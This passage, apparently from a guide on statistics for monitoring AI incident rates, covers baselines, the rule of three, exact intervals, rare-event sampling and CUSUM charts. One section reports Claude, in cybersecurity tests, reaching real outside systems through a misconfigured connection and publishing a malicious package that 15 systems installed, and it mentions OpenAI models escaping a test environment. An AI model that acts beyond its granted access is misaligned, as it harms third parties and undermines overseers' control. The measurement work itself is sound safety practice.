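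Their evidence against relying on the algorithms is much stronger than their evidence for relying on experts. To show what people could add, they read the media reports on driverless cars and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in the data in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They didn't convene a panel, and they already knew the history. They acknowledge that these events mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safely each car drove. A fair test would give several experts only the media reports, have each pick turning points independently, and compare their choices with the mandatory records.

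A change-point model can suggest when a rate shifted, and people with access to the change log, the grader's history and data on the mix of use can work out why. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) says that after such a shift, the developer may have to suspend its old calibration and build a new one.

### Re-baselining

Re-baselining means calculating a new baseline after a lasting change. NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend it only if the change is statistically significant, has been traced to a real change in the process, and has lasted for enough data points.

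They demonstrate the reasons with dice, rolling a die 15 times and then adding 20 to each of the next 12 rolls to imitate a large improvement. An analyst who recalculated the limits from the first four improved results got limits that were too narrow, and three later rolls raised false alarms. When the results then fell to around 15, an analyst who had never recalculated would mistake this serious decline for success, because the results were still far above the original limits.

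The guide's example of missed hospital appointments shows how easily a baseline can move by accident. Before a trial of text-message reminders, the average was 20. An analyst then included the new data in the baseline, which lowered the average to 18.9 and hid the improvement. Fixing the baseline at the first 16 weeks made the improvement visible again. The reminders weren't its only possible cause, because the hospital had also begun giving more appointments to high-risk patients, who miss fewer of them. Three months later, recalculating the limits from the start of the trial gave an average of 11 and revealed a recent deterioration that the old limits had hidden.

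The three conditions allow a developer to raise the baseline when incidents become more frequent. A new model that doubles the incident rate meets all three, because the change is significant, lasting and has a known cause. If the developer then recalculates the baseline, the chart will show the doubled rate as normal and stable.

A stricter rule prevents this: the developer may raise the baseline for its target only by the amount that a change in measurement explains. It must lower the baseline after a lasting improvement. As a formula,

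$$B_{\text{new}} = \min(m\,B_{\text{old}},\ r_{\text{new}})$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ is the new rate and $m$ is the effect of the change in measurement, taken from a side-by-side comparison. If the measurement hasn't changed, $m$ is 1.

For example, a chatbot might have a baseline of 10 incidents per 100,000 conversations. Its developer introduces a new model and a new grader in the same month, and the measured rate rises to 18. Regrading a sample of old conversations with the new grader gives 12, so $m$ is 1.2. The baseline for the target becomes 12, and the rise from 12 to 18 is a 50% deterioration. The developer can still centre its control chart on 18 to detect further changes, as long as the chart also shows a line at 12. The deterioration stays on record until the rate returns to 12 or someone outside the product team accepts the higher level in writing.

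Under this rule, a lucky period could set a baseline that the system can't maintain, so the developer should lower the baseline only after enough incidents to rule out chance. If the mix of use has changed, the developer should compare standardised rates and report the ordinary rate alongside. The estimate of $m$ is also uncertain, especially for rare incidents. If there is no overlap from which to calculate it, for example because a supplier has withdrawn the old grader, the developer should treat the whole rise as real until it has evidence to the contrary. This is a good reason to keep old conversations where permitted, and to avoid changing the model and the grader at the same time.

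## How much evidence rare harms require

A developer needs enough incidents to rule out chance before it lowers a baseline or announces that a harm has become rarer. For the most serious harms, it may have few incidents or none. A clean record in testing is weak reassurance. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people use language models so much that events nobody saw during development can become prominent after release.

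### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot has had $n$ conversations without an incident. If the true rate is $\theta$ and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand discussed the problem for medicine in a 1983 paper that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls seminal. The numerator depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for counting matching records from a sample, uses a 90% level, so its bound is $2.3/n$. At 99%, the bound is $4.6/n$.

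To support a target of one incident per million conversations, a developer therefore needs 3 million conversations without any. Even a good system will often fail this test. If its true rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of a clean record. The developer can make the test fairer by allowing a few incidents over a longer period, as long as it fixes the number in advance:

| Incidents allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing at half the target rate |
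|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 46% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 77% |

A large chatbot has 3 million conversations in less than a day, so the hard part is grading them. If the grader catches only a share $Se$ of incidents, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(Se \times n)$. A developer that tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour and finds none needs a higher bound, about $6/n$, to be 95% confident about all 20 at once.

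Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate requires about 100,000 conversations in which a perfect grader finds no such behaviour. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would still occur nearly 30,000 times daily.

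#### Clean results on safety tests

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests made of harmful prompts. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a harmful reply, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is large enough.

For rarer harms, a clean result on AdvBench should hardly change anyone's estimate of the harm rate. Suppose a developer thinks that harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely. A clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%, while a single harmful reply raises it to 61%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. When $\theta$ is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds that the harm rate is $\theta$ rather than $\theta/2$. These rates apply to chosen prompts,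 not to ordinary use.

### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to travel without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

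The requirement grows if the cars do have fatal crashes, or if they must be shown to be better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock used 95% confidence throughout. For the last row of the table, they also required 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
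| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

Confirming a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety before release. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. After release, the distances are easier to reach. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

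*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is right about large improvements. For cars with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, RAND's normal approximation gives about 70 million miles, which can't be enough, since even cars with no deaths need 275 million. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula. It hardly affects the 11 billion figure, because the cars would have about 99 deaths over that distance.

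The website Driverless Future points out that RAND counts deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Fatal crashes fit the assumption of independence better. With the website's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, counting crashes raises the required mileage by about 9%, to 300 million miles.

### Exact intervals for a few incidents

Once incidents have occurred, the developer needs a lower bound as well as an upper one. The usual approximation for a count $k$ is $k \pm 1.96\sqrt{k}$. Kalra and Paddock suggest exact intervals as an alternative when there are fewer than 30 events. The exact Poisson interval, which Frank Garwood published in 1936, consists of every mean that makes the observed count reasonably likely. Its limits solve two equations:

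$$P(N \ge k \mid \mu_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(N \le k \mid \mu_U) = 0.025$$

Dividing $\mu_L$ and $\mu_U$ by the exposure gives the interval for the rate.

| Incidents | Exact 95% interval | Usual approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 19.3 to 40.7 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 80.4 to 119.6 |

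(The upper limit for zero incidents is 3.7 here because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% above it. The rule of three leaves 5%.)

#### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic reviewed these runs of its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. With so few incidents, the estimated rate needs an exact confidence interval.

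In each case, Claude had been doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.2. In these test runs, Anthropic told Claude to attack computers and left out the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

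The interval also accounts only for chance, not for the choice of what to count. The three incidents involved six runs, and counting runs instead would double the rate to 4.3 per 100,000. But four of those runs were repeats of the same exercise and involved attacks on the same organisation, so they were hardly independent.

Anthropic's search also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

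Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts gives a rate more than 2,500 times lower than the original 2.1 per 100,000 runs. The lower rate is weak evidence of safety because the wider search included training runs, logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The most informative denominator would be the number of attack exercises with a live connection. If only some of the original 141,006 runs had a live connection, the rate among those was higher than 2.1 per 100,000.

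### Confirming an improvement

Confirming that a rate has fallen takes more incidents than estimating it roughly, because both periods are subject to chance. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever its mean. For two periods of equal exposure, this gives a simple formula for the number of incidents that the first period must have:

$$\mu_1 = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{2\,(1-\sqrt{\rho})^2}$$

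Here $\rho$ is the new rate divided by the old one, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The last column applies to a chatbot that starts with 3 serious errors a month.

| True fall in the rate | Incidents needed in the first period | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 5 months |
| 50% | 46 | 15 months |
| 25% | about 220 | 6 years |
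| 10% | about 1,500 | 41 years |
| 5% | about 6,100 | 170 years |

The chatbot developer with a budget of 120 serious incidents a year could confirm the 42% yearly cut on its budget path, because doing so requires about 70 incidents in the first year. Confirming a 5% cut would require 51 years of data before the cut and another 51 after it, so the developer could not check a yearly target of 5% for a harm this rare.

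With too few incidents, a real improvement will usually look inconclusive. If the first period has 10 incidents and the rate then halves, the developer has about a one in four chance of a statistically significant result. A very long baseline can roughly halve the number of incidents needed to detect a change. Fewer incidents are also needed when the difference is very large, as with Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes. These figures assume a single comparison on a date chosen in advance. Repeated checks need stricter thresholds for significance.

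#### Injury rates in construction

In workplace safety, an older field than AI, companies have compared incident rates for decades with too few incidents to do so reliably. US employers calculate a total recordable incident rate, the number of injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid or disrupt work, per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 people). Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and executives use it to judge managers.

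*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) shows how imprecise an injury rate is when it is based on few injuries. The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles, but the increase is not statistically significant. A company needs about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05.

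Hallowell and colleagues also tried to predict injury rates from 15 years of monthly records at ten construction organisations. They concluded that the rates were 96% to 98% random, and that predicting future rates required at least 100 months of data. These results deserve some caution, because the stated total of 3.26 trillion hours would mean about 11 million full-time workers per organisation, which can't be right. But the Poisson intervals don't depend on those records, and they are enough to show that most yearly comparisons between small contractors are largely noise. The same is true of yearly comparisons of an AI developer's severe incidents, even if its product has hundreds of millions of users.

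### Learning more from few incidents

A developer that can't wait for more incidents has to bring in other information. Each way of doing so relies on an assumption that the incident count itself can't confirm:

| Method | Additional information | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian estimate | Earlier records or expert judgement | The earlier evidence applies to the current system |
| Pooling | Incidents in other products | The products have similar rates |
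| Precursors | More frequent, milder events | Their link to serious incidents stays the same |
| Weighted sampling | Extra cases of dangerous kinds | The sample covers every important kind of failure, with known weights |
| Tail extrapolation | How close test cases come to failure | Use resembles the tests, and the pattern continues |

#### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimate combines the new data with a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before the data arrive. The gamma distribution is convenient for incident rates. A gamma prior with parameters $a$ and $b$ has the same effect as having already seen $a$ incidents in $b$ units of exposure. After $k$ more incidents in $E$ units, the updated distribution is also a gamma distribution, with parameters $a+k$ and $b+E$. Its mean is

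$$\frac{a+k}{b+E}$$

Suppose a new chatbot has a target of one incident per million conversations. One analyst starts with a weak prior, equivalent to half an incident in zero conversations. Another uses the previous version's record of 6 incidents in 2 million conversations as the prior.

| | Weak prior | Previous version's record |
|---|---|---|
| **After 1 million conversations without an incident** | | |
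| Mean rate per million | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Probability that the rate is below target | 84% | 8% |
| **After 10 million conversations without an incident** | | |
| Mean rate per million | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the rate is below target | over 99.9% | 98% |

After a million conversations, the analysts reach nearly opposite conclusions from the same data, but after ten million they largely agree. Until then, the answer depends on whether the old version's failures predict the new one's well. An analyst who thinks they are only partly relevant could count the old record at a quarter of its weight, which gives a 61% probability of meeting the target. A developer should choose several priors before it sees the data and publish the results for each, so that it can't pick the most favorable one afterward.

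Williams and colleagues use a simple method related to the weak prior. Before dividing one incident rate by another, they add half an incident to each count and one to each number of conversations, so that the ratio stays finite even when a count is zero.

#### Pooling across products

Suppose a company has ten products, each with 300,000 conversations and no incidents. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 10 incidents per million conversations for each product. Pooling all 3 million conversations lowers the bound to 1 per million, but that bound applies to the products' average rate, so one product could have a rate of 10 per million if the other nine had a rate of zero.

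Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each product's estimate towards the group's average, with the largest shifts for products with little exposure. If similar products average 2 incidents per million conversations, and the analyst gives that average the weight of a million conversations, the prior is equivalent to 2 incidents in 1 million conversations. A product with no incidents in 500,000 conversations then has an estimated rate of 1.3 per million instead of zero. One with 4 incidents in the same number of conversations has an estimated rate of 4 per million instead of 8.

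These estimates are reasonable only if the analyst has no prior reason to think one product is riskier than the others. A shopping assistant's clean record shouldn't lower the estimate for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

#### Precursors

A precursor is a more frequent, less harmful event thought to come before or predict a serious incident. For a coding agent, it could be an attempted file deletion that a permission check blocks. If the agent makes 150 such attempts a month and causes 3 serious deletions, the developer can collect the 46 events needed to confirm a halving in less than ten days by counting attempts, rather than in 15 months by counting serious deletions.

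The calculation works only if the serious incidents fall along with the precursors. The serious rate is

$$\theta_{\text{serious}} = \theta_{\text{precursor}} \times q$$

where $q$ is the share of precursors that become serious. A developer might train the agent to avoid the commands that the check blocks, while it goes on using commands that get through. The number of blocked attempts would fall, $q$ would rise, and the serious deletions might continue as before.

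Counting precursors also doesn't make the level of the serious-incident rate more certain. If 5 of 500 precursors became serious, the estimate of $q$ is 1%, but its interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. The interval is wide because only five incidents were serious, and collecting more precursors alone does not narrow it.

Safety managers have long assumed a fixed ratio between minor and serious injuries, an idea from the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between recordable injuries and deaths, and concluded that the two have different causes. Their own results weaken that inference, because a real association would be hard to detect if injury rates are mostly noise and deaths are rare. The finding is still a good reason not to assume a fixed ratio without evidence.

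A precursor is more convincing when the serious incident can't happen without it. All four of Anthropic's incidents required an open internet connection in a test that should not have had one. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

#### Sampling more of the dangerous cases

Like Meta, a developer can sample more heavily where incidents are likely and reweight the results. Suppose 1% of conversations concern self-harm, and one in 1,000 of these contains an incident. If incidents occur nowhere else, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one incident on average. A sample of 100,000 conversations about self-harm would contain about 100, and multiplying the rate in that sample by 1% gives the overall rate to within about 20%. But if other conversations have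 an incident rate of 1 in 200,000, this estimate misses a third of all incidents, so the developer has to sample those conversations too.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's replies. The tester draws replies from a different model that misbehaves more often, then weights each harmful reply by how much likelier or less likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

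Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and the substitute model write reply $x_i$, $m$ is the number of replies, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the substitute model by adjusting the original model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, while ordinary sampling with that many replies would usually find no harmful ones.

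The same experiments show why one reply per request is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts per request. Rewording a request also made a difference. When another model paraphrased a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower estimate is unverified because 10,000 ordinary replies are too few to check a probability that small.

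Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure that the substitute seldom produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts, but the substitute gives it once in 10 million. A sample of 10,000 replies from the substitute has only a 0.1% chance of including it, so the estimate will nearly always be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

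Other methods don't use a substitute model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many replies with the original model and repeatedly shift computation to the unfinished ones that seem closest to a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million could become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Both methods need a score that measures progress towards a failure, and they may waste computation if the failure arises in replies that looked safe.

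Attacks by expert testers also overrepresent dangerous cases by an unknown amount, as do OpenAI's difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues tried to convert results on those prompts into real rates for GPT-5.4, using the relationship between test scores and real rates for earlier models. Replaying ordinary conversations gave a better estimate than this conversion in 6 of 9 categories.

Attacks can still be strong evidence about whether a model is safe. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take thousands of ordinary prompts if the harm rate were around 0.1%. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however often it succeeds.

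#### Extrapolating from the tail

Even if every test ends without a harmful reply, some prompts come closer to producing one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast failures in deployments larger than the test. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred or a thousand prompts of the kind the model will receive.
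2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour.
3. Convert the ten highest probabilities into scores, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

For example, the worst prompt in 100 might have an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$, and the worst in 1,000 might have $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, for the worst prompt in 10,000, and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

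The line has some basis in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, but the forecast depends on it holding beyond the range of the test. In experiments on instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Forecasts of the chance that at least one reply would be harmful, which is closer to what a developer needs, were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test prompts.

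Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation. A language model wrote all the prompts, and the test and deployment prompts came from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when earlier ones fail. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, but they suggest that developers use past traffic or small trials to keep the test prompts realistic.

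Angell and colleagues used a similar approach to forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, with good results. However, they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so for most of the "unseen" prompts, the test set probably included other paraphrases of the same request.

A developer deciding whether to release a model can use tail extrapolation to learn that a failure absent from its tests will probably appear at scale. But the estimates can be off by a factor of ten, which is much larger than the improvement most targets require, so they can't confirm that a model meets a target.

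## Detecting a change while incidents arrive

Calculations of how many incidents are needed to confirm a change usually assume a single comparison on a date chosen in advance. But a developer with a live product checks its incident rate every day or every week to catch a rise quickly. Each check adds to the chance of a false alarm, so continuous monitoring needs its own methods.

### Why weekly significance tests fail

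Suppose a chatbot's incident rate equals its baseline and never changes. Every week an analyst compares all the data since launch with the baseline, using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. If the counts are large enough for the normal approximation, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one check, 19% after ten and about 32% after a year. If the analyst never stops checking, a false alarm is certain. Testing each week's data separately raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a year to $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%.

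In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a version of this mistake that is common in industry. The method compared a grader's scores with human labels over a rolling window and repeated the statistical test whenever a new score arrived. It raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams with no change. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

### Average run length

The average run length is the mean number of periods until a monitoring rule raises an alarm. It should be long while the incident rate is normal and short once the rate has risen. If every period has the same independent chance $p$ of an alarm, the average run length is $1/p$.

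Suppose a chatbot averages 2 serious errors a month, and its developer wants to know if the average rises to 4. A three-sigma chart has its upper limit at $2 + 3\sqrt{2} = 6.2$, so seven or more errors in a month raise an alarm. At the normal rate, that happens in 0.45% of months, or about once every 221 months. At the higher rate, it happens in 11% of months, so the alarm takes nine months on average. Lowering the threshold to six errors reduces the average delay to under five months, but false alarms then occur about every five years instead of every 18.

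The time to a false alarm varies widely, so even with an average run length of 221 months, the developer has a 24% chance of a false alarm within the first five years.

### Charts of the gaps between incidents

When incidents are very rare, most monthly counts are zero and are little help in detecting a change. A g-chart plots the number of opportunities, such as conversations, between incidents, and a t-chart plots the time between them. A g-chart is usually the better choice for AI systems, because growth in use looks like a higher incident rate on a t-chart.

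If the average gap is $\bar x$ opportunities, the g-chart's limits are

$$\bar x \pm 3\sqrt{\bar x(\bar x + 1)}$$

The upper limit is about four times the average gap. In an example from *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, 16 of 2,193 babies showed signs of oxygen shortage at birth, and 518 births in a row without a case would signal an improvement. This signal is weaker than people might expect from a "three-sigma" limit, because gaps vary so much that about one in 55 will exceed the limit even if nothing has improved.

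Gap charts are poor at showing deterioration. The g-chart's lower limit is zero, so no gap is short enough to raise an alarm. An analyst can calculate a lower limit for a t-chart from the exponential distribution, which describes the time between independent incidents. For a system with one severe error every 60 days and a false-alarm chance of 0.135% per gap, that limit is two hours. Even a tenfold rise in the error rate would rarely put two errors that close together.

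*Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes a more sensitive version that checks the elapsed time only after several incidents. With the same chance of a false alarm per check, it would raise an alarm if four severe errors arrived within 28 days.

### The cumulative sum

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from successive periods, so several slightly bad months can together raise an alarm. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. Machine-learning researchers often call it the Page–Hinkley test, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) shows that the two are mathematically equivalent.

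For monthly counts $Y_t$, the CUSUM is

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + Y_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\ln(\mu_1/\mu_0)}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the normal mean, $\mu_1$ is the harmful mean that the developer wants to detect, and $k$ is the reference value. The sum starts at zero and rises when a month has more than $k$ incidents. It can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that would hide a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a limit $h$.

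For the chatbot, $k$ is $(4-2)/\ln(4/2)$, or about 2.9. Rounding it to 3 keeps the sums in whole numbers. Here is a year in which the mean doubles after June, with an alarm limit of 6:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | **7** |

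The CUSUM raises an alarm in December, six months after the change. The three-sigma chart never does, because no month has seven errors.

One invented year proves little, but the average run lengths favour the CUSUM too. They assume independent Poisson counts and a CUSUM of zero at the time of the change:

| Rule | Months between false alarms | Months to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Six errors in a month | 60 | 4.7 |
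| Seven errors in a month (three-sigma) | 221 | 9.0 |
| CUSUM reaches 5 | 188 | 5.2 |
| CUSUM reaches 6 | 412 | 6.2 |

With a limit of 6, the CUSUM has about half as many false alarms as the three-sigma chart and detects the doubling nearly three months sooner. At two extra serious errors a month, the earlier detection spares users about six. Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl* documents free software that calculates such run lengths.

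The CUSUM's advantage disappears when the rise is large. If the mean jumped from 2 to 12, the three-sigma chart would have a 95% chance of an alarm in the first month, compared with 84% for the CUSUM. Many developers will want both, using the three-sigma chart to detect sudden failures and the CUSUM to detect lasting, moderate increases.

Small increases take much longer to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM to notice when a company that hosts AI models starts giving worse answers, and gives an approximate formula for the delay:

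$$\text{average delay} \approx \frac{h'}{KL}$$

Here $h'$ is the limit on a logarithmic scale, and $KL$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount of evidence per period once the rate has changed. For monthly counts it is $\mu_1\ln(\mu_1/\mu_0) - (\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. This equals 0.77 for a rise from 2 to 4 and 0.22 for a rise from 2 to 3, so the smaller rise takes about 3.6 times as long to detect at the same limit.

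Published delays can also make a strict limit look better than it is if they leave out the runs in which it missed the change. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing system for clinical risk models, tried three CUSUM limits on 48 runs with an artificial drift. No limit detected the drift in every run, and the average delays excluded the runs each limit missed.

#### Changing exposure

If use of the chatbot doubles at a constant incident rate, a CUSUM with a fixed reference value will raise an alarm after about six months. The remedy is to recalculate the reference value each month from that month's exposure $E_t$:

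$$k_t = \frac{(\rho - 1)\,r_0 E_t}{\ln \rho}$$

Here $r_0$ is the baseline rate and $\rho$ is the harmful rate divided by the baseline rate. If the developer wants to detect a doubling and use has grown enough that 3 errors would now be normal, $k_t$ is $3/\ln 2$, or about 4.3. More use also provides more evidence per month, so the developer needs to recalculate the limit $h$ after use grows a lot.

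A developer that knows which conversations are riskier can adjust for the mix as well. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives the version that hospitals use, which adds a score after every patient:

$$W_i = y_i \ln Q - \ln(1 - \pi_i + Q\pi_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ died and 0 if not, $\pi_i$ is the predicted chance of death, and $Q$ is the factor by which the odds of death must rise for the chart to be designed to detect it. With $Q = 2$, the death of a patient with a predicted risk of 2.5% adds 0.67, while the death of one with a risk of 54% adds 0.26.

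Every chatbot conversation has a tiny risk, so an incident adds nearly the same amount to the sum whatever the topic. The adjustment for risk comes almost entirely from the harmless conversations. A harmless conversation with a predicted risk of 1 in 1,000 subtracts ten times as much as one with a risk of 1 in 10,000, so a shift towards riskier topics doesn't by itself raise the sum. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008) recommends this kind of CUSUM, without the adjustment for individual risk, for rare health events such as birth defects.

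#### A CUSUM of gaps

A developer can also update the CUSUM at each incident instead of each month. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, uses the gaps $X_i$ between incidents:

$$C_i = \max(0,\ C_{i-1} + k - X_i)$$

Short gaps now raise the sum. Bourke worked out the best $k$ and $h$ for each size of increase and calculated the average number of incidents before an alarm:

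| Increase in the rate | Incidents to alarm, with a false alarm every 100 incidents | Incidents to alarm, with a false alarm every 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 21.1 | 31.9 |
| 2 times | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| 3 times | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| 5 times | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| 10 times | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Making false alarms three times rarer delays the detection of a doubled incident rate by only 37%. If a system makes one severe error every two months, a chart that gives one false alarm per 100 incidents will give one about every 17 years. If the error rate doubled, the chart would take about a year to raise an alarm, and roughly 13 severe errors would occur in that time. That is too slow for the chart to be the only way of monitoring such a serious harm.

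#### Estimated baselines and clustered incidents

These run lengths are correct only if the developer knows the normal mean exactly. Suppose it estimated a mean of 2 from two years of data, but the true mean is 2.4, which would be a sampling error of ordinary size. The CUSUM with a limit of 6 would then raise a false alarm every 86 months instead of every 412.

In *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for disease surveillance. They set the limits as though the estimated baseline were exact and aimed for an average run length of at least 150 periods. The chart had a 40% to 60% chance of missing this target, depending on the normal mean and the length of the baseline. If the baseline period had no incidents, the usual calculation produced a chart on which any single incident raised an alarm.

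Their solution is to choose a limit that achieves the intended run length with high probability, whatever the true mean. They tested it on records of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in returning travellers. Given some prior knowledge of the normal rate, the method detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. A more cautious limit means that a real rise in the rate takes longer to detect.

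Clustered incidents also cause false alarms. Bourke tested a chart designed to run for an average of 100 incidents before a false alarm (its average run length). In the test data, very short and very long gaps between incidents were more common than the exponential distribution predicts. The average run length fell to 44 incidents with moderate clustering and to 20 with stronger clustering.

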